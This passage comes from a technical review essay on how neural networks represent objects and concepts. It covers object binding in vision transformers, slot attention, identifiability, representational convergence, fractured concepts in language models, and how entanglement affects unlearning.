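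Later work showed that object outlines can emerge without DINO's training method. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found outlines of comparable quality in networks trained without labels in other ways, including MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) also found outlines under ordinary training with labels when the architecture was different. All these measurements compare attention with a mask, and a mask of the whole foreground can combine several objects. They don't test whether the network can change one object independently of another.

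### Which patches belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked for more than an outline. They trained a probe to decide whether two patches, with activity $x$ and $y$, belong to the same object:

$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled objects. The probe multiplies the two patches' activities because a weighted sum can't distinguish pairs from the same object from pairs from different objects. Suppose every patch of a mug has the value +1 and every patch of the table has the value −1. The product of two patches' values is 1 if they belong to the same object and −1 if they don't. Their sum is 2 or −2 for the same object and 0 for different objects, so no single cut-off on the sum separates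 the two cases.

The researchers tested networks on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Since most pairs of patches come from different objects, always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching crops and filling in hidden patches | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Predicting labels | 84.2% |
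| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

MAE's attention outlines objects about as well as DINO's, yet the probe barely beat the baseline on MAE. A network can therefore separate foreground from background without clearly representing which patches belong to the same object.

Li and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2-Large, using the probe to isolate a "binding" component of each patch's activity and shuffling it among the patches. A newly trained readout then separated individual objects less well (average IoU fell from 35.1% to 28.2%), and the network did worse on DINO's training objective. When the researchers instead replaced each patch's component with the average for its true object, the IoU rose to 37.0%. So the activity they altered matters to the network, though shuffling other directions of a similar size might also do damage.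 The researchers say they haven't established that binding causes better performance. The interventions also changed all the objects in a picture together, so they don't test whether each object can be controlled independently.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the accuracy figure hides a strong effect of distance. For two patches of the same object $d$ patches apart, the probability that the probe answers "same" roughly follows

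$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

On one set of photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. If the network gave each object its own label, distance wouldn't matter. The part that doesn't fade, $c$, seems to depend partly on the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than at separating two objects of different classes. Comparing the similarity of the patches directly showed only about half this gap, so similar appearance doesn't fully explain the effect.

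Singal also reports that the probe groups a part, such as a handle, with its mug as readily as it groups two patches of the mug. This is weak evidence that the network fails to separate parts, because the probe's training labels presumably counted the handle as part of the mug.

### Objects hidden by other directions

Some methods look for objects without training a probe by grouping patches with similar activity, since the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object (*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, 2026). This grouping works much worse on DINOv2 and DINOv3 than on the original DINO, although the newer networks are better at most tasks.

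Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, traced the problem to a few directions that carry smooth spatial patterns even when the input is white noise. In the medium-sized DINOv3, 2% of the directions accounted for 65% of the variation on photographs. Similarity scores give every direction equal weight, so these patterns obscure the objects. When the researchers shrank these directions, the share of photographs in which the method located an object rose from 42.5% to 68.1%. Shrinking the same number of random directions made no difference. When they added DINOv3's pattern to the original DINO, it became as poor at locating objects as DINOv3.

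The cause appears to be a training loss for individual patches, which requires the network to predict hidden patches from their surroundings. Lin and colleagues trained two small networks that differed only in whether they had this loss. The network with the loss kept the patterns through to its last layer and was worse at object discovery. A trained probe can ignore these patterns, which may be why DINOv2 did so well in Li and colleagues' test. So a network may still contain information about an object's outline when an unsupervised method fails to find it.

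### Parts are harder to find than objects

Finding parts without labels is harder than finding objects. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) attributes this to different parts of an object having very similar features. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, also attribute it to patches that contain pixels from two parts. They examined more than 26,000 foreground patches and found that those on a boundary had less distinct features, which blurs the predicted edges. Adding boundaries from an ordinary image-segmentation method improved the results without further training.

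*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) argues that part-level structure is already latent in networks trained without labels. Its network restricts each attention head to a separate subspace, which encourages the heads to specialise in different regions. In grouping parts, it beat existing methods by 12 points of average IoU across five benchmarks. The subspaces are built in, but training determines which parts they respond to.

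These studies measure how well predicted regions match labelled parts. A good match would make it possible to outline a bird's wing in an image, but it wouldn't show that the wing's representation can be changed without affecting the body's. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINO and found that they were spread over many neurons, so changing one part separately in DINO would probably involve directions rather than single units. The paper also found that segmentation relied on concepts for boundaries.

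### Reserving a vector for each object

Slot-based models build some of the separation into the architecture. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave a network a fixed number of vectors, called slots, that compete for the features of an image. If $M_{ij}$ measures how well feature $i$ matches slot $j$, the slot's share of that feature is

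$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

The shares for each feature add up to one, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Each slot then updates itself, mainly from the features in which it has a large share, and the process repeats, three times in this case. A decoder draws each slot separately and combines the drawings, and training compares the result with the original image.

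The number of slots, the competition and the separate drawing are built in, but the network has to learn which features to group. No slot is reserved for a particular kind of object, because the slots start from random values and share the same weights. On pictures of simple rendered solids, the model's groups scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, compared with 60.4% for a version that replaced the competition with an ordinary network. The score left out the background, so it doesn't show whether the model kept the background in its own slot.

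### When objects can be recovered from images

Recovering true factors from unlabelled examples takes assumptions, as the bell-curve example showed. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, make assumptions about how objects produce pixels. Suppose a scene has several objects, each described by its own group of quantities, and let $I_k$ be the set of pixels that change when object $k$ changes. The first assumption, compositionality, is that no pixel depends on two objects:

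$$I_k \cap I_j = \varnothing \quad \text{for } k \ne j$$

The second, irreducibility, is that an object doesn't split into independent pieces. For every division of its pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}$$

where $J_S$ records how the pixels in $S$ respond to small changes in the object's quantities, and its rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change.

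If an apple is described by the width of its body and the angle of its stem, the body can change in one way, the stem in one way, and the two together in two ways. Since 2 equals 1 + 1, the theory treats the body and the stem as separate objects. If the width is replaced with an overall size that scales both parts, the body can still change in one way, but the stem can now change in two. Together they can change in only two ways, which is less than 1 + 2, so the theory no longer treats them as separate objects.

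Brady and colleagues prove that a model recovers the objects if it can reconstruct every scene from its slots and its decoder is compositional. The proof requires both the true rendering process and the model to be smooth and invertible, but the objects needn't be statistically independent. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends the theory to unseen combinations of objects.

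The guarantee does not extend to separating the quantities within an object. The model may store these in any smooth, invertible code, so the apple's size and its stem's angle could be thoroughly mixed inside one slot. Photographs also break the assumption that each pixel depends on at most one object. A shadow on a table depends on both the table and the object that casts it, and a pixel that shows a glass depends on the glass and whatever is behind it.

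### Slots on photographs

For photographs, researchers usually add slots to a pretrained transformer such as DINOv2. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected four such models to language models and compared them with the transformers' original patch features. With Phi-4, DINOv2's patches scored 65.5% at locating an object from a description, and the best slot model scored 43.9%. On other tests, slots still did worse than patches even with 144 slots instead of seven.

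Some of the loss happens when the model writes information into the slots. In one model, FT-DINO, a linear probe identified an object's category from its slot 49% of the time. Averaging the original patch features within the same groups instead raised this to 61%. In another model, DINOSAUR, the two methods did equally well, so slots don't always lose this information.

Slots do better when a network handles new combinations with limited resources. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained models to answer questions about rendered scenes and tested them on objects with unseen combinations of shape, size and material. On one dataset of textured objects, replacing DINOv2's patches with slots raised a small question-answering network's accuracy from 58.8% to 71.1%. With a larger network and more varied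 training data, patches reached 85.4% and slots 82.5%. On the two other datasets, slots and patches differed by at most 3.5 points in either direction in the corresponding comparisons, so the benefit of slots depends heavily on the data.

Adding a second level of slots hasn't solved the problem of finding parts. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) tested one model that splits objects into parts and another that groups parts into objects. The two models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the labelled parts in photographs. They assigned more than 96% of the parts whose assignment could be checked to the right object, but these made up less than 1% of all labelled parts. The training objective doesn't specify what a part is. A chair could be one thing, or a back, a seat and legs, or dozens of surfaces, and several of these divisions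 may reconstruct the image equally well.

### Backgrounds as cues, and attributes on the wrong object

If most training photographs of camels show a desert, a classifier can use sand as a cue for "camel". This lowers the training loss, as a good representation of camels would, but causes mistakes when a camel stands in a field. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) addresses such shortcuts by masking out the background before classification. Because masking changes the input, it can help a classifier that hasn't learned to separate object from background. The paper also reports that models trained for segmentation find objects better than slot-based models do.

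Backgrounds may also interfere when a model answers questions about a picture. Dev and colleagues used an object detector to find whatever a question mentioned and blacked out the rest. On POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is present, this raised the accuracy of the vision-language model Qwen-2.5-VL from 78.7% to 81.9%. Most of the gain remained when they left the object's patches unchanged and replaced only the background patches passed to the language model. They conclude that the interference arises mainly in the language model. But some of the gain may come from the detector, because if the named object is absent and the detector finds nothing, the whole picture is blacked out and "no" becomes an easy answer. On CV-Bench, which relies more on spatial relations, the gain was only about one point.

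A model can also recognise all the objects and attributes but combine them wrongly. Li and colleagues mention image generators that put sunglasses and a sun-hat on both a dog and a cat, when each animal should have had only one of the two. To avoid such errors, a network has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which object.

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that vision-language models do this partly with codes for position. The researchers showed a model four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one. When they replaced that object's position code inside the model with another object's, the model could retrieve the other object's colour instead, which shows that it uses these codes to answer.

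Models don't always store position with the object, though. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers copied the activity of patches showing coloured squares from one picture into another. This didn't reliably change the model's answer about the squares' order, and further interventions indicated that background patches also carried the order. Removing the background to isolate an object may therefore also remove information about where the object is. This may explain why, when Dev and colleagues deleted irrelevant patches instead of blacking them out, accuracy improved on POPE but fell on CV-Bench.

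## Do large models fracture their concepts?

An image generator that puts a sun-hat on the wrong animal makes its mistake in plain view. Kumar and colleagues worry more about faults that don't show in the output. They call the retrained skull an "imposter", because it looks right but has the wrong machinery behind it, and they suspect that large language models could be imposters too. Their argument has four premises:

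1. Two networks can give the same outputs and have very different internal organisation.
2. Conventional training tends to produce fractured organisation.
3. It still does so in large models trained on vast amounts of data.
4. Fracture harms a model's ability to generalise, to create new things and to go on learning.

Someone could accept everything about the skull and still doubt that large models have the same fault, or that it does them any harm.

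### Equal outputs

The two skull networks show that networks can match in every output and still differ inside. The best objection is that these networks only had to draw one picture, and such pairs may be rare among networks that have learned something difficult. Huh and colleagues cite a 2018 theoretical result by Balestriero and Baraniuk that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activity. The skull networks are an exception to any general law of that kind.

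A language model's outputs are some evidence of how it organises its concepts, though they are hard to interpret. A language model meets inputs it wasn't trained on, and a fractured model may well generalise to them differently from a unified one. The skull network meets no such inputs, so no test of its outputs could expose an imposter.

### A patchwork by default

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning is part of the problem. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It needs some arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use, so training can push it to build a cruder version just for calculus. People usually learn the two in order, and a child who can't yet count ignores calculus.

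*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a more general account. It compares a student who memorises sums one by one with a student who learns how to carry. Knowing that 7 + 5 is 12 doesn't tell the first student what 8 + 5 is. Freeborn thinks deep networks tend to end up like the first student. A large network has room to treat each region of its inputs separately, so there are many patchwork solutions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can even memorise random labels. Gradient descent finds patchwork solutions easily because it works by small local improvements. Once the network gets every training example right, reorganising its solution doesn't lower the loss.

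On this view, unification requires steady pressure towards simpler solutions and a task with a regularity that the network can represent. A network trained on modular addition with weight decay had both, and it eventually grokked. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that giving each number its own token also helped. A language model that learns arithmetic from general text has no simplicity pressure aimed at arithmetic, and it often receives numbers broken into fragments.

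Modular addition is a stylised case. Freeborn uses it as biologists use a model organism, because it shows the process clearly. That is a fair reason to study it, but the example doesn't show how strong the same forces are elsewhere. The evidence on what training finds first is also mixed. The transformers trained on five hidden processes reached a compact, factored representation within hundreds of steps and only later added the complicated links between processes. That result is about factoring, not reuse, but it is evidence against a general rule that disordered representations come first.

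The claim about stability is too strong as well. Freeborn writes that without weight decay a network stays in its memorised state indefinitely, but Sheppard and colleagues' transformers usually grokked without it, though much later. Language models also never get every training example right, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their loss can nearly always fall further, so it's less clear why a patchwork would be stable for them.

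Freeborn illustrates the patchwork with a network that approximates a doughnut-shaped surface by joining many flat facets. This seems a poor illustration, because any network built from ReLU units and weighted sums computes a function made of flat pieces, including networks that add numbers by adding angles. He concedes that local pieces can capture real structure if they are coherently organised.

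### Why scale might help

Large models might fracture their concepts less than networks trained on a single picture, which are under no pressure to reuse a rule. A network that had to draw millions of faces could avoid a lot of duplication by representing their symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues take this possibility seriously and call it "holistic unification". Grokking might be one way for it to happen. But they argue that fracture could survive where people most want help from AI, because new hypotheses, algorithms and styles of art are by definition rare in the data.

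Huh and colleagues argue that scale and training on many tasks make models' representations converge. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as neighbours. Vafidis and colleagues similarly expect convergence when the tasks are diverse enough to cover the underlying quantities together. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems trained on many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. They also note that the match between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

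Researchers have since disputed how much of the trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models can look more alike by chance. Global measures, which compare all the distances or similarities among the test inputs, give even unrelated models a score above zero, and this score grows with the width of the layers. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled one model's inputs so that captions no longer matched their images, and used the resulting scores to set a new zero point. After this correction, the trend remained mainly in measures of whether models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, which chance affects much less. With ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs, two unrelated models would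 score only 0.01.

However, the correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 models. They traced this to the correction for choosing the best pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language model size kept its original direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

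Context also changes a concept's representation in similar ways across language models. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed words in prompts about topics such as feelings or sensory properties, and measured how each word's representation moved. The pattern of movements in one model helped predict the movements in another. On one measure, a model's agreement with the most capable model correlated at 0.78 with its score on a test of general knowledge, but at only 0.31 with its size.

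These studies compare one model with another, so they don't test for reuse within a single model. Models could agree perfectly and still all be fractured. But agreement is evidence against training producing an arbitrary patchwork each time, because different models would then probably end up with different patchworks.

Having many tasks doesn't clearly lead to reuse either. A network with spare capacity can handle a new task by adding a new piece, and larger models have more of it. Huh and colleagues rely on a bias towards simple solutions to prevent this, so their case depends on how strong that bias is in practice.

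### Chickens, thumbs and Othello

Kumar and colleagues first looked for fracture in the behaviour of language models. They told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They concluded that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 got the sum right every time, whatever the objects.

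Their other examples come from GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed at the same task with the words of a sentence. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's. These examples are now dated, and Kumar and colleagues expected that later models could fix any particular error.

Even for the models of the time, errors like these don't prove fracture. GPT-3 might have had a single adder that received the wrong numbers when the question was about animals. In the sentence task, GPT-4o changed "I am" to "We are", altering a word it had been told to leave alone. A single procedure for replacing words would make this mistake if a bias toward correct grammar interfered with it, which would be entanglement rather than fracture. Correct answers don't prove unification either, because GPT-4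 may have merged its ways of counting or may have several that all work.

Researchers have found collections of narrow rules inside models. In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. An analysis published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2024 found that the network updated this representation with many local heuristics. A person would instead learn one rule for capturing pieces and use it everywhere. One of the network's heuristics applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and the next two squares in the row were occupied.

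Freeborn cites the same network as an example of a model discovering structure. Both descriptions can be right, because the network can use hundreds of separate rules to update a single representation of the board. The rules may also be more orderly than they look. If the rule for A4 has shifted and rotated copies for other squares, the set would resemble the families of curve detectors in InceptionV1, which repeat a computation in a regular way.

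The findings on arithmetic are similar. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models relied on a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. Lindsey and colleagues found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the answer as around 92. A rough estimate can still be part of a general method. If another part of the model computes that the answer ends in 5, the two results together give 95. To show fracture in Kumar and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to find that the model uses different heuristics for the same sum in different contexts, for example when adding pencils and when adding chickens.

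### The same text in several codes

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, avoided this problem by controlling the contexts themselves. A language model reads text as numbered tokens. They made up to eight copies of the vocabulary, each with its own numbers, and wrote an equal share of the training text in each copy. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the token numbered $t$ became

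$$t + jV$$

in copy $j$. It is as if a library printed half its books in a cipher. The two halves have the same grammar and the same statistics, so a reader who noticed this could learn everything once. "Compartmentalisation" is their name for what happens when a model learns each version separately.

Every added copy made learning harder. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss as a model with one. A model with unlimited capacity that shared nothing between copies should need about eight times as many, so this one may have shared a little. The final loss also rose with the number of copies at all six model sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. The added difficulty came from learning structure twice. When the second code contained random tokens instead of language, the model learned English as well as it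 did without the second code.

As with the skull, these networks could represent a unified solution that training from a random start did not find. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting values, the penalty disappeared, even though training was free to pull the values apart. They could also train a model on one code and then duplicate its vocabulary, and it soon worked in all the codes without the usual penalty. The models trained from a random start also bear on Freeborn's explanation, because they settled into a patchwork even though a unified model achieved a much lower loss on the training objective.

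The obvious remedy is to show the model the same passage in two codes, like a translation. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but when there were only two codes, this didn't reduce the extra loss. With eight codes, the extra loss at a billion parameters stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 until translations made up somewhere between a quarter and half of the data, and then fell to about 0.2. In a smaller model, stronger weight decay allowed the same improvement with six codes.

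Another remedy added a term to the loss that rewarded similar activity for the same passage in two codes. This removed more than 80% of the extra loss with six or eight codes, 26% with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate have no explanation for the pattern. One possibility is that eight copies waste more capacity than two, so merging them would help the model more. That would partly support the optimists, since concepts that appear in many contexts would be the most likely to become unified. The result for two codes also depends on the settings. In a follow-up test that compared each passage with 512 others instead of 32, the extra loss fell from about 0.15 to 0.09.

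This is a deliberately extreme case. Real languages share names, numerals and borrowed words, which a model can use to connect the languages. Howe and Wingate also trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. The models did only slightly better when the two languages shared a vocabulary than when each had its own, which suggests that they shared little between the languages, at least early in training. The larger models had too little training to support conclusions about scale.

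In another test, a small model learned facts about 15,000 invented people. Trained only on biographies, it recalled 83.8% of the facts. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, its recall from biographies fell to 18.8%. With a separate vocabulary for each format, it recalled 51.5%. Sharing tokens therefore led to interference instead of reuse. The researchers chose the number of people to strain the model's capacity, so a larger model might not have had this problem.

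They acknowledge that compartmentalisation may disappear at larger scales. They cite 2025 tests by Goldman and colleagues in which leading language models, answering without extended reasoning, often failed to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia had it only in another. Separate stores of knowledge would explain this, but a model with a single store could also fail to find the fact when asked in the other language.

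### Three dots and three fingers

Vision models offer a test of natural concepts because images can show the same concept in different forms. The number three, for example, can appear as a handwritten digit, three raised fingers or three balls. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) asked whether changing two into three moves a model's activity in the same direction in every setting. They tested 46 models on ten changes of this kind, including clean to dirty and young to old.

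Within each setting, they paired every image of two with a similar image of three and averaged the differences in activity to get a direction. They then measured how well this direction matched the differences in another setting, using the average cosine, and compared the result with that for random pairs of images. With $m$ settings there are $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different settings, and the fragmentation score is

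$$F = \frac{\text{pairs in which the direction transfers no better than chance}}{m(m-1)}$$

The score is the fraction of pairs of settings between which the direction does not detectably transfer. For numbers, there were four settings (digits, fingers, dots and spheres) and so 12 ordered pairs. In a vision transformer trained on labels, the direction did not detectably transfer for 8 of them, a score of 0.67. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, scored 0. For clean to dirty, the vision transformer scored 0.92 and CLIP scored 0.08.

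The table gives the share of tests, over all 46 models, in which a direction did better than chance:

| Change | Within a setting | Between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that transfer is easy when the visible signs stay the same. A horse has roughly the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, but a handwritten 3 doesn't look like three fingers. Captions could help here, because the word "three" can accompany both images, but they aren't always necessary. In MAE, which is trained without text, the direction for dirtiness in kitchens worked almost as well on other rooms (a cosine of 0.57) as those rooms' own direction did (0.65).

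For all ten changes, models whose directions were more consistent within settings also transferred better between settings. This fits the optimists' expectation that better representations are more unified, although Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other.

A model can score 0 without having anything close to a single shared concept. CLIP's directions from two to three had an average cosine of 0.66 within settings but only 0.19 between settings. The score counts any statistically detectable transfer, however weak, so testing more images would tend to lower it. It also describes only the last layer, so a model might have one counting mechanism whose results lie along different directions there, or several mechanisms whose results lie along the same one.

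### Does factoring help with new combinations?

Fracture did some harm in the models that read several codes, which needed more data and used up capacity on duplicates. Kumar and colleagues claim broader harms. They expect a fractured model to handle unfamiliar material poorly, because it applies general principles only in some contexts. Success on unfamiliar problems would count against this prediction. Their main evidence about creativity is the weight sweeps of the picture-drawing networks, which is suggestive, but varying one picture is a narrow kind of creativity.

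*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether well-organised representations help generalisation, as they should if disorganised ones harm it. Each network received perfectly factored inputs, with a horizontal position $x$ and a vertical position $y$ encoded by separate units, and had to draw a blurry spot at that position. No training picture had its spot in the central part of the image, so the network saw every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but not the combinations that would put the spot there.

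It failed on the missing combinations, typically drawing several spots instead of one. Liang and colleagues found that it was overlaying pictures it had seen. If $D(x, y)$ is the picture it draws, then for a new combination

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar{y}) + D(\bar{x}, y)$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ stand for averages of the inputs from training. One part of the result comes from spots with the right $x$ and the other from spots with the right $y$. The factoring at the input had gradually worn away, as each later layer mixed the two positions further.

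The networks did much better when changes to the architecture or the training data forced them to turn each position into a picture before combining the two pictures. This could work because a round blurry spot is the product of a vertical stripe at $x$ and a horizontal stripe at $y$, so a network that has drawn both stripes only needs to multiply them.

This experiment shows that a factored representation in one layer doesn't guarantee good generalisation, even if that layer looks tidy when studied alone. The later layers also have to keep the parts separate until they combine them correctly. The experiment doesn't show that entanglement is harmless, since the networks that failed had become entangled.

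### Removing biology from a language model

Kumar and colleagues also expect disorganised models to be harder to change. One way to test this is unlearning, which removes some of a model's knowledge while keeping the rest. If the knowledge being removed relies on the same parts of the model as the knowledge being kept, removing it should damage what remains.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on the English Wikipedia. They restricted training so that text about biology could change only the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For a tenth of the other text, they switched these weights off, so the model also had to work without them. These rules applied for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%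 of training, depending on the model. The longer they applied, the further apart the model's activity on biology and on other subjects became, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

They then tried to remove the biology from all six models with three standard methods, and measured the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting:

| Method | What it does | Damage in the most disentangled models |
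|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the loss on biology while training on other text | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | Scrambles internal activity on biology text | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Pushes the weights away from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower |

The baseline is the model that had ordinary training throughout. The effect is in the same direction each time, but the results for WDR overlap within their margins of error. RMU did very little damage to any model, and the model with only 20% special training did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

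Earlier studies of entanglement and unlearning varied the data or the unlearning method, so changing only the model is an improvement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their special training may have changed more than entanglement. It confined much of the biology knowledge to a small group of units and weights, which made the model more modular as well as more factored. The most likely alternative explanation is that unlearning was easier because the knowledge was in one place, in which case separate directions spread over all the units might not have helped. Wybitul and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations because they measure only how far apart the final layer's activity is for different subjects.

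The experiment also leaves out fracture, which could cause a different problem for unlearning. If a model stores one copy of a fact for biographies and another for questions and answers, removing one copy would leave the other intact. A test that used only the removed copy's format would miss the remaining one.
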